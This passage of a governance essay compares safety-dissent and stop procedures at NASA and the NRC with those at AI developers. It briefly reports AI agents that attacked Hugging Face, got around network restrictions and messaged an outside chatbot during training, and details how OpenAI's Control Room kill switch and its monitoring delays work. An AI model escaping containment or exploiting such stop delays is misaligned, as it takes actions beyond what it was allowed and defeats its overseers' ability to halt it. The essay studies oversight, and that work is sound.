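These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, including emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Even then, the Act won't help most engineers at AI developers, because it exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, the stage at which OpenAI's agents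 attacked Hugging Face.

### Who ordered the pauses of 2026

Developers stopped work several times in 2026, at considerable expense. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each job to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes all this to "we". Altman said publicly that the company had acted because its models' capabilities were advancing so quickly, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, but he was not necessarily the person who ordered the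 pause.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after another agent got around its network restrictions. Micah Carroll, who leads preparedness work there, said that the most capable models would remain stopped "until we have hardened our systems further" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). OpenAI would not restart until it had proved that the gap was closed and had made further attempts to break the system. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet (The Insider, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*). Again, OpenAI published the conditions for restarting but did not name the person who decided that it had met them.

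Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its models after three incidents that came to light in July, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some had to wait for human review or a better monitor, according to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), a Russian news report. Mills and Sabin (2026) point out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had earlier suggested it wouldn't need to pause if its safeguards were followed. In February it had dropped a pledge to stop training at a fixed capability threshold unless it could be sure of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who argued that making such promises alone made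 no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The pauses show that a company can stop without such a pledge. But when stopping is discretionary, staff can't cite a rule to insist on it.

In late November, Anthropic announced a further delay of at least six weeks for its latest model. Reports differ on what it delayed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay in release. The difference matters because a model can cause harm inside the company's own network before it is released. Johnson also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he could extend the delay if he and his colleagues were not satisfied with their progress by January. His statement is the clearest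 public sign of who controls any of the pauses, and it suggests that the company's top leadership does.

Staff below executive level can still have the authority to stop, and OpenAI's August announcement describes an example. If its monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof that failed on Deepwater Horizon, and staff don't have to find an executive before pausing. The procedure also goes further than anything Carlucci and colleagues found.

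The rule is still narrower than a reactor operator's duty. It applies once the monitor raises an alert, so it doesn't clearly cover an engineer who notices something the monitor has missed. It gives the job to three teams, so each could assume that another is handling it. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't cover what happens to someone who halts an expensive run unnecessarily. Anthropic has given a similar power over single tasks to a software monitor, which blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and notifies a person. Published accounts don't specify which Anthropic staff may halt a whole training run. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can delay a release, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, but a committee is too slow to stop an agent at night.

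### The kill switch that failed

An incident on September 20 tested OpenAI's new arrangements. A model in training found a way to send messages to an outside chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until staff shut it down by hand.

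NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the run's failure to stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The staff seem to have taken that failure as evidence of how dangerous the run was. The reactor operators' standard guards against this mistake by requiring them to shut down the reactor whenever the automatic system should have done so and hasn't. If OpenAI's monitor gave the alert its highest priority, the 30-minute rule also required a pause about two hours before the run was paused.

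In November, OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room. Every research job receives an identity number, and before producing any output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If a researcher or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room withdraws the permission. The job's other programs may keep running, but they get nothing more from the model, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains. The stop therefore doesn't depend on the job obeying an instruction to end itself. If Control Room breaks down or someone attacks it, the models stop until it is working again. This already applied to frontier research in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

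An outage at a laboratory would idle chips and delay experiments, but in a service that people depend on, one fault in the central system would shut everything down at once.

OpenAI says the model's output ends at most 35 seconds after an order to stop. An agent that acts every two seconds could take about 17 more actions in that time. The wait for the order can be much longer. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting suspicious activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, the agent would have an hour before anyone ordered a stop, enough for 1,800 actions. Letting the monitor trigger the stop automatically could remove most of that delay, but it would also cause more false stops.

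It is too early to tell how well this works in practice. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room, and no figures on how often it has ended a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. A count of false alarms would be especially useful, because having none would probably mean that staff and monitors were waiting too long to stop jobs.

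## When a committee accepts a known risk: formal dissent and independent review

OpenAI's Control Room can cut off a model in 35 seconds, but people then have to decide whether the work should resume. They may know about the danger and go ahead anyway, as the launch committee in the invented case did. They will often be right, because every flight, reactor and new drug carries some known risk. But it is hard to tell whether a group carefully considered the risk before accepting it, drifted into accepting it, or had the decision pushed through by a few people.

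A group can decide badly even when its members have all the facts between them. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of students choose among three candidates for a student office. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers divided it among the members, fewer than a quarter did, because members mostly discussed what they all knew. An engineer who is the only person to have read the logs is in a similarly weak position at a committee meeting, even if nobody wants to silence her.

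### The night before Challenger

NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 is unusually well documented, because a presidential commission questioned nearly everyone involved. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's two booster rockets. NASA rated them "Criticality 1", which meant they had no backup and their failure could destroy the shuttle. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, and in July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* recounts that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall centre, then waived the constraint six times in a row. The senior officials who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

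On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Cold rubber is stiffer, so the O-rings might seal too slowly. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), and a lot of soot had blown past them.

The engineers raised this with Marshall by telephone at 5:45 pm. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager there, understood them to be recommending a delay. He advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme one level up. But Reinartz thought the engineers were only raising questions. He later confirmed to the commission that it was his decision not to take the matter to Aldrich.

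A larger group joined a second call at 8:45 pm. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, presented the evidence from the cold launch. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that much more soot had got past on the cold launch, but he had no data to quantify his concern. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, then gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

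Marshall's managers did not like it. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was "appalled" but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the accepted case for flying. At some point that evening, he also complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April.

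Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said that they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided among themselves, and Lund changed his position.

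At about 11 pm, Thiokol's booster manager, Joe Kilminster, told NASA that the company now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke up. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, had been urging the NASA managers beside him to delay. He tried again after the call, and they told him it was not his concern. Shortly afterwards, Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich about the ships due to recover the boosters but did not mention the O-rings. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

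### Who had to prove what

Before a launch, a contractor normally has to show that its hardware is ready, but that evening, Thiokol's Lund told the Rogers Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said he hadn't noticed the switch until days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, told Boisjoly that he could never have found such proof, because only one of the six joints failed. If Boisjoly had "proved" that cold joints fail, the other five would have been counterexamples.

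The participants compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which had launched on both warm and cold days. Including the flights without damage would have helped. All four launches at 63°F or below had produced damage, compared with only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used records from before the launch to estimate at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, the temperature when Challenger took off. They had the advantage of knowing which variable to examine, but even a tenth of that figure would have justified waiting for a warmer day.

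The witnesses disagreed about how hard NASA had pushed. McDonald testified that Thiokol "was directed to reassess all the data", according to an early account in the Rogers Commission's hearings, while Mulloy insisted that Thiokol itself had asked for the break. Mason said that NASA's remarks made little difference to him, but Lund said they had made him wonder what he had missed. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". That conclusion could be true even if Mulloy never gave an order, because a supplier can usually tell what its customer wants.

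Boisjoly stopped arguing partly because he accepted that managers were entitled to overrule him. But Kilminster alone signed the fax recording the new recommendation, and it did not mention that the engineers still objected. Marshall's director, William Lucas, told the commission that he would have opposed the launch had he known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers were against it. He said this in hindsight, and he did know that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching. Still, a page of objections attached to the fax would have made it much harder to tell him that the matter was resolved.

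### The normalization of deviance

After years of studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan came to doubt that NASA's managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she traced the problem to 1981, when hot gas first damaged an O-ring, which the design did not allow for. Engineers examined the ring and judged that it could survive worse, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return made slightly more damage seem acceptable on the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, a process in which people gradually come to treat a departure from their own standards as normal, which can happen even when they follow every rule.

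Aldrich's testimony fits her account. The booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody logged it in the system that would have brought each case to his office.

People also put too much weight on past success. Mulloy pointed out that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing launch rules. But even with a 12% chance of disaster on each flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be about 5% (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05). That record rules out a very dangerous shuttle, but not one that kills its crew every ten or fifteen flights. It was also little guide to the risk of launching at 31°F, since none of the 24 flights had launched in nearly such cold weather.

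Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents, thought Vaughan attributed too much to culture and too little to power. He argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that the engineers opposed launching in freezing weather and had not come to regard it as normal, but people with authority over them prevailed. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, partly supports him. It records testimony from Thiokol's engineers that they had been discussing the joints, especially how they behaved in cold weather, for years.

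Perrow better explains what happened on 27 January, and Vaughan better explains why the shuttle was still flying with those joints. Even Boisjoly told the commission that test results had made him comfortable with flying at ordinary temperatures. It matters which explanation applies because the remedies differ. A group that has drifted needs an outsider to compare its current practice with its original standard, and a right to dissent won't help if none of its members sees anything to object to. Engineers who see the danger but lose the argument need a way to take their concern beyond the manager who overruled them.

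### Columbia and Davis-Besse

NASA lost a second shuttle in a similar way. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had come loose on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and managers now saw it as a maintenance problem. The engineers assessing the strike wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests, all of which failed. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, stopped one of them after asking around and finding nobody with a formal requirement for the pictures.

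The engineers needed to show that the pictures were essential, but they couldn't tell how bad the damage was without them. One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email that described the refusal as bordering on irresponsible, but did not send it. He later explained that he hadn't wanted to go over his superiors' heads. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The investigators concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been risky but feasible if NASA had understood the damage early in the flight.

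Ham's team turned down an inexpensive way to find out how great the danger was, so it never knowingly accepted that danger. A committee that does this can't later claim to have weighed the risk.

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, made a comparable decision in 2001. Inspectors had found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through some reactors' lids, and the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to check theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor by 31 December, but the agency compromised and let it run until 16 February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the high-pressure water.

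Nobody was hurt. The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced the decision, and that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The NRC's chairman disputed this. The staff had estimated that the risk of operating for a few extra weeks was small, and FirstEnergy later admitted that it had given them false information about its inspections. But the NRC did not need proof that the lid was failing, because its standard is reasonable assurance that a plant is safe, and there is little assurance when a reactor's owner hasn't inspected a vulnerable part.

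### How NRC staff can dissent

The NRC has two formal procedures for staff who disagree. Non-concurrence lets an employee refuse to endorse a document while it is still a draft (NRC, 2020). A Differing Professional Opinion is a written challenge to a position the agency has already adopted (NRC, 2023).

| | Non-concurrence | Differing Professional Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Who can file | Employees who wrote, contributed to or are reviewing the draft | Most employees, and contractors |
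| Who reviews it | Managers handling the document | Normally a panel of three |
| Who decides | The senior manager above the person who signs the document | The head of the office that produced the position, or a deputy |
| What the dissenter can do next | File a Differing Professional Opinion once the NRC issues the document | Appeal to the executive director, or to the Commission for offices that report to it (employees only) |
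| What happens meanwhile | The document normally waits | The position stays in force |

The panel's rules are meant to keep it independent. The dissenter can nominate members, and the panel should normally include one of them. The chair usually comes from another office and can't be the dissenter's supervisor. The panel must not consider the dissenter's motives or qualifications. It must also write a short summary of the dispute and ask the dissenter to check it, which is useful because reviewers can easily replace a hard question with an easier one.

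The decision is less independent than the review because the panel only advises the decision-maker, who normally leads the office whose position is disputed. An employee who loses can appeal within 15 business days, and the decision on appeal is final. Contractors can't appeal, although they may see things that employees don't.

An opinion doesn't automatically halt the disputed activity. If it appears to raise an immediate danger to the public, the programme's manager must alert senior officials, who act "as appropriate". Otherwise the activity continues, and the dissenter must go on carrying out the policy she thinks is wrong. Under the 2023 rules, the NRC aimed to decide within 135 business days and to settle an appeal within another 77, or about ten months in total. Non-concurrence is much stronger in this respect, because the NRC generally can't issue the document until the process is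 complete, although the 2020 revision added a way to sign a document sooner.

### Michael Peck and Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. After the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), reported a newly discovered fault nearby, NRC staff concluded that an earthquake on it would shake the plant no harder than an earthquake on the larger Hosgri fault, for which the plant had already been assessed. They thought PG&E could simply add the new fault to its safety documents. Peck argued in his opinion, published as the NRC's *Diablo Canyon Seismic DPO*, that this required a licence amendment.

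In the summary the Santa Barbara Independent printed as *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, Peck said the reactors were running outside the limits assumed in their licence, though he noted no immediate or significant safety issue. The local newspaper New Times reported that he wanted both reactors shut down until PG&E had its licence amendment.

Peck tried both procedures, starting with a non-concurrence, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon*. He filed his Differing Professional Opinion in the summer of 2013, and an NRC memo forwarded it to Eric Leeds, whose office was responsible for reactor licensing. The panel finished its work in May 2014, according to an internal NRC email. It found that PG&E did not need an amendment. Peck appealed the decision, but the NRC's executive director, Mark Satorius, rejected the appeal on 9 September 2014 on the grounds that Peck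 had defined the plant's licensing basis too narrowly. The process took about fourteen months, during which the NRC did not order the reactors to stop.

Opponents of the plant criticized both the result and the secrecy. In *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety* (2014), Friends of the Earth accused the NRC of suppressing the inspector's report for more than a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had obtained internal NRC emails, had little doubt that Peck's findings were correct. The NRC's rules keep a dissenting opinion largely internal until the case closes, so that outside pressure doesn't sway the reviewers. That aim is reasonable, but the rules also mean that people living near a plant may not hear of a safety dispute until it is too late to influence the result.

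Peck did not change the NRC's decision, but his dissent left a written record that let other people check the agency's reasoning after his case ended. In a court challenge, Friends of the Earth's *Petitioner’s Filing of the Underlying Decision from Which the Petition Arises* (2014) cited the panel's report as the first public evidence that the NRC had approved PG&E's change without a licence amendment. The group also petitioned the NRC over the faults, and NRC's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2017) shows that the agency was still handling that petition more than two years after Peck lost his appeal. The California Public Utilities Commission later considered Peck as a candidate for the plant's independent safety committee.

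### Faster reviews and staff trust

In March 2026, the NRC shortened both procedures. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports a new target of 11 to 21 business days for a Differing Professional Opinion, down from 135. Non-concurrences should now take 11 to 15 business days, compared with 59 historically. The reviewers will work on nothing else until they finish, and a new screening tool will rank each dispute by its importance to safety.

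The pressure for this came partly from Congress. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to ensure that the effect of a dissent on decisions and schedules is "commensurate with the safety significance" of the disagreement. At a 2025 workshop convened by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) for former NRC commissioners, leaders and staff, one theme was that the agency should hear differing views without devoting disproportionate resources to them. Mike King, the NRC's executive director, said that many past disputes had not been very important to safety and that the agency had been slow to resolve them.

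A faster review also helps dissenters, because if a reactor keeps running in the meantime, a correct objection protects the public several months sooner. But the old rules gave a panel 75 business days for its report alone, and four weeks seems short for a dispute like Peck's, which involved both seismology and licensing law. Screening could also settle a case before the review begins, because the disputants may disagree mainly about how serious the problem is. The managers who let Davis-Besse run until February, for example, thought the extra risk was small. In two trials, the NRC finished in an average of 7.5 business days, but both were non-concurrences, so they reveal little about how a panel would perform.

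The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, and staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer. Colleagues may settle most disagreements by talking, as the rules encourage them to. Staff may also expect that dissenting would harm them without improving the decision. The NRC was concerned enough about reprisals to study them in 2018, and it lists that study among its reasons for revising both sets of rules. In 2016, seven of its engineers raised an electrical fault through a public petition, signed as private citizens. They evidently did not think the internal procedures were enough.

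It would be more useful to know how many dissents changed a decision, and how the dissenters' pay and promotions compared with those of their colleagues over the next few years. The 2023 rules allow the programme's staff to ask the inspector general how many employees have complained of reprisals and how many of those complaints investigators upheld. But that count will miss people who have already given up on complaining.

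### NASA's separate technical authority

The Columbia investigators recommended a technical authority that would control technical requirements and any waivers, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA headquarters would fund it, so that its engineers could say no to the programme without depending on it for their budget.

NASA's version has separate authorities for engineering, safety, and health. Their staff work alongside the people building a spacecraft but answer to their own managers, and their funding doesn't come from the programme. A programme manager needs the relevant authority's agreement to depart from a requirement it controls, whereas Mulloy could waive a constraint on his own boosters.

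Anyone at NASA can also file a formal dissent against a decision they think is important enough for higher management to review. The two sides try to write down the facts they agree on, then their positions and reasons, and present these to the next level of management in both the programme and the technical authority. The dissenter gets a written decision, which goes into the programme's records, and may keep appealing as far as the NASA Administrator. The programme may proceed at its own risk in the meantime, but it must inform the next level of the technical authority. In an emergency, people can argue the case aloud and do the paperwork later, so the process could have been used on 27 January 1986, the night before the Challenger launch.

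In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned more of the tank's foam. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them and explained his reasons publicly. He said that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue. The flight went well, but one success doesn't show that the risk was acceptable, just as successful flights before Challenger didn't show that the O-rings were safe. The decision is notable because Griffin knew exactly who disagreed and why when he accepted the risk.

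Separate authority also mattered in 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station on its first crewed flight. The capsule leaked helium, and five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station. Boeing was confident the capsule could bring the crew home. NASA's engineers could not agree on how the thrusters would behave, and the dispute went to an agency-level review under Administrator Bill Nelson. In August, NASA decided to bring Starliner back without the crew.

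The capsule landed safely, so the astronauts would probably have survived the trip. Instead, they stayed in orbit until March 2025, on a mission planned to last about a week. That was a long extra stay for what now looks like a false alarm, but the decision was sound, because Boeing had to show that the thrusters would work and could not do so convincingly. The process behind the decision was less impressive, and a NASA investigation published in February 2026 criticised the agency's leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware. The dispute had reached the right person, but being able to escalate a dispute doesn't guarantee that people will argue it well at lower levels.

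### A second hearing for every loser

Almost every decision disappoints somebody, and if everyone who is disappointed can demand a review, managers may spend their time defending old decisions, and a stubborn minority may get its way by exhausting everyone else. Staff might also hold back their best arguments from the first meeting if they expect a second.

The NRC's experience suggests that this fear is exaggerated, at least where people have to put their case in writing. If all ten of its yearly disputes needed a three-person panel working full-time for 21 business days, they would take 630 working days. That is a year's work for about three people, in an agency that employs more than 2,000. The NRC also won't rehear an issue without significant new information, so a dissenter can't keep resubmitting the same complaint.

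A review can be worthwhile even if the dissenter is wrong. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave groups a problem in which each member held different pieces of the evidence. Groups whose members began by disagreeing were more likely to find the best answer, even when none of them had favoured it at the start. Having to answer an objection seems to bring out facts that members would not have mentioned if they had all agreed.

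Delay costs more than staff time if the activity has to wait for the review. Suppose that one in twenty dissents against a product launch is right, meaning the launch would cause $500 million of harm before a review could finish, and that reviewers recognise half of those. Pausing for review then saves an average of $12.5 million per dissent ($500 million ÷ 40). If each day's delay costs $1 million, a three-day review is worth waiting for, but a 21-day review isn't. A company that wants dissent to suspend a launch should therefore start by making its reviews quick. It could pause only for harm it can't undo, and let work continue during other reviews.

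The objection is much stronger when the people who made the original decision also review it. They have already heard the argument, so they will probably give the same answer a few weeks later. The review needs at least one person who took no part in the original decision, and ideally the person who makes the final decision has no targets that depend on the result.

### What a legitimate acceptance needs

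The launch committee in the invented case recorded its decision in one line. It could have written something like this:

> Ana Ruiz, head of product, accepts the following risk. On Tuesday night, the coding agent read another team's storage with a password it had found by chance. We believe the exposed password was an isolated mistake and that customers will restrict the agent more tightly than we did. The engineer who reported the incident disagrees, and her statement is attached. This acceptance lasts 30 days, or ends sooner if an agent obtains a properly stored password or we learn that a large customer has given the agent free access to its network. Our two pilot customers have read this note and still want to use the agent.

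Naming Ruiz as the decider matters because a group can easily act without anyone taking responsibility. Hardy said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, while Thiokol's managers changed their advice after hearing from Hardy and Mulloy. Lucas relied on what Reinartz told him. The officials with formal authority over the launch didn't know there was anything to decide. A named decider can't assume that somebody else has taken responsibility. She also needs to be senior enough for the harm at stake, and OpenAI's on-call staff were not when they let the evaluation continue in June 2026.

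Whoever accepts the risk should write down their reasons before the work goes ahead. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant delay a safety inspection, but its full written justification came about a year after the decision, when workers had already found a hole in the reactor vessel head. People who explain a decision after seeing its outcome are likely to choose the reasons that sound best.

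The dissent should be in the dissenter's own words and should go with the decision to every higher level. Otherwise, "the engineers oppose this" can become "we discussed the engineers' concerns" after two meetings. When an NRC office sends the Commission a document that is the subject of a Differing Professional Opinion, it must enclose the case file. A recent NRC staff paper on reactor inspections reported a non-concurrence about the criteria for setting aside minor findings. The Commission still approved those criteria in *Staff Requirements* (2026), but the commissioners could see from the paper that they were overruling someone.

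An expiry date counters the drift that Vaughan described. A 2% chance of disaster may be acceptable for one flight, but over 25 flights it adds up to about a 40% chance of at least one disaster (1 − 0.98²⁵). Someone who approves each flight separately never has to consider that cumulative risk. When an acceptance expires, whoever decides on renewal should have to justify the total risk so far and the risk still to come, not just sign it again. Repeated renewals should go to someone more senior, since Mulloy handled all six of his waivers himself.

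Conditions for reopening can end an acceptance between those dates. If NASA had accepted O-ring damage only for temperatures at which the shuttle had already flown, the acceptance would have lapsed on 27 January, when the forecast was colder than any previous launch. Marshall would then have needed a new case for flying in the cold, and Thiokol's engineers would not have had to win an argument against it at ten at night.

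A committee can still write plausible reasons for a bad decision, and if it has to fill in the form for every small risk, it will soon do so without thinking. A developer could reserve the full record for risks that might cause serious harm outside the company, and require only a name and a sentence of explanation for the rest.

The people who bear the risk are the hardest to include in the decision. When a risk threatens astronauts' lives, NASA's rules require the technical authority to agree, the programme manager to accept the risk, and the astronauts or their official representative to consent. This works because the crew is small and understands spacecraft. Challenger's crew had no chance to consent or refuse, because nobody told them about the argument over the O-rings. An AI developer can give its business customers a similar choice by telling them which risks it has accepted. But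 it can't ask everyone a released model might harm. OpenAI, for example, could hardly have asked the people of Tumbler Ridge to approve its threshold for calling the police.

Giving every outsider at risk a veto would block every release, including those that would make most of them safer. Someone else has to represent them, such as a regulator or an outside evaluator with no stake in the launch. That representative needs to see both the committee's decision and the dissent early enough to object before the release. A representative may be too cautious or grow too friendly with the company, but without one, only people who stand to gain from ignoring the danger to outsiders would weigh it.

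## Internal channels at AI companies

An NRC employee who loses an argument about safety can file a written dissent, and a panel will review it. Employees of AI developers have to rely on whatever reporting channel their company has set up, and most companies keep the details private. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its policy. This followed a public row over agreements that seemed to require staff to ask permission before going to a regulator (Transformer, *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*). The current version (OpenAI, *Raising Concerns Policy*, January 2026) is thirteen pages long, up from three.

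### How a concern moves through OpenAI

Suppose the engineer in the invented case works at OpenAI, and on Wednesday afternoon she still thinks the launch committee was wrong. The company would prefer her to discuss this with colleagues, because safety questions usually require a lot of background knowledge. But she may go to the Compliance team at any time. She can write to them openly or use the Integrity Line, introduced in April 2024, which lets her stay anonymous while Compliance asks her follow-up questions (OpenAI, 2026). If only three people have read the log, anonymity will protect her less.

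Compliance tracks the concern and discusses it with experts on the subject. They may end the review if they conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter or have decided it. Otherwise, Compliance can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand information from leadership. Compliance tells the engineer when the review is over.

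The policy gives her no way to send the concern to either committee herself. She also has no stated right to appeal if Compliance ends the review early.

Under the policy, staff can report weak safeguards, gaps in testing or an "emerging risk from new model capabilities" without having to show that anyone has done anything wrong. This makes the policy much better suited to new dangers than the promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

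OpenAI makes firmer promises about reports of misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or bypassing security controls, than about safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. After a check for conflicts of interest, an investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved, and the reporter normally gets an update within 30 days. OpenAI sets no deadlines for handling safety concerns and states that its review of them is not a formal investigation.

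Whether a report counts as misconduct or only as a safety concern can depend on intent, which a reporter seldom knows. An intentional breach of OpenAI's AI safety policies is misconduct. If a team deliberately skipped a required test, a report about it should get an investigator and an update within 30 days. If the team forgot the test, the report may count only as a safety concern, although the untested model is just as dangerous. A sensible reporter would describe the facts and ask Compliance to consider them under both categories.

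### Who decided, and what they knew

When Compliance reviews a safety concern, it checks whether "the right decision makers" are making or have made the decision "based on sufficient information". If not, it informs them or escalates the matter. The review therefore does not assess whether the decision itself is good.

That would have helped with some of the failures before the attack on Hugging Face. If someone had reported them to Compliance, the test should have caught both the on-call staff's decision of 27 June and the leaders' decision in July to resume the evaluations without knowing about the message board.

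The test does very little to stop the right people from knowingly accepting a risk. The senior managers who decided not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge user had heard from the employees who disagreed, so their decision would probably have passed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, makes the leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". If the chief executive accepts a risk, the right person has therefore made the decision, and Compliance can ask only whether he had enough information.

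Compliance's own test also doesn't mention the quality of the reasoning, although OpenAI asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. The four Thiokol managers who approved the Challenger launch had the authority to do so and had heard the evidence, so a review of who decided and what they knew could easily have missed their mistake about the burden of proof.

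The engineer should therefore look for a fact the launch committee lacked, which would give Compliance grounds to send the decision back. If she says only that the committee was too relaxed, she is only expressing disagreement.

There is a good case for limiting the review in this way. Compliance officers are seldom qualified to make the difficult technical judgement of whether a model's safeguards are strong enough. If they could overrule the experts, employees who lost a technical argument could take it to people who understood it less well. OpenAI is also right that disagreement is not misconduct. If every disputed launch led to a formal investigation, with interviews and searches of people's messages, managers might stop writing down honest estimates of risk.

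Courts often review officials' decisions in a similar way. A judge usually asks whether the official had the power to decide and considered what the law required, without judging the merits. But courts in many countries can also strike down a decision that no reasonable official could have made, and the judge doesn't work for the official. OpenAI's test has no similar safeguard against unreasonable decisions, and its Compliance staff may have to tell their own chief executive that he knew too little.

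None of this explains why there is no deadline. Compliance could acknowledge a safety concern within two days, and promise an answer within three weeks, before it has judged the concern or interviewed anyone. It could also tell the engineer which people made the decision and why. She might still disagree, but she would know they had considered her objection.

### Anthropic's reports to the board

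Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main policy on catastrophic risks, took effect in July. It lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients including the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

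Anthropic commits to investigating reports promptly, correcting any problem it confirms, and documenting both the reports and its findings. It also updates the board every quarter on all reports, including those it found unsubstantiated. It must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

The quarterly update is the most useful part, because directors learn about a complaint even if the executives who handled it thought it was baseless. They can then ask, for example, why six people complained about the same test. At OpenAI, a safety concern that Compliance closes doesn't have to reach the board.

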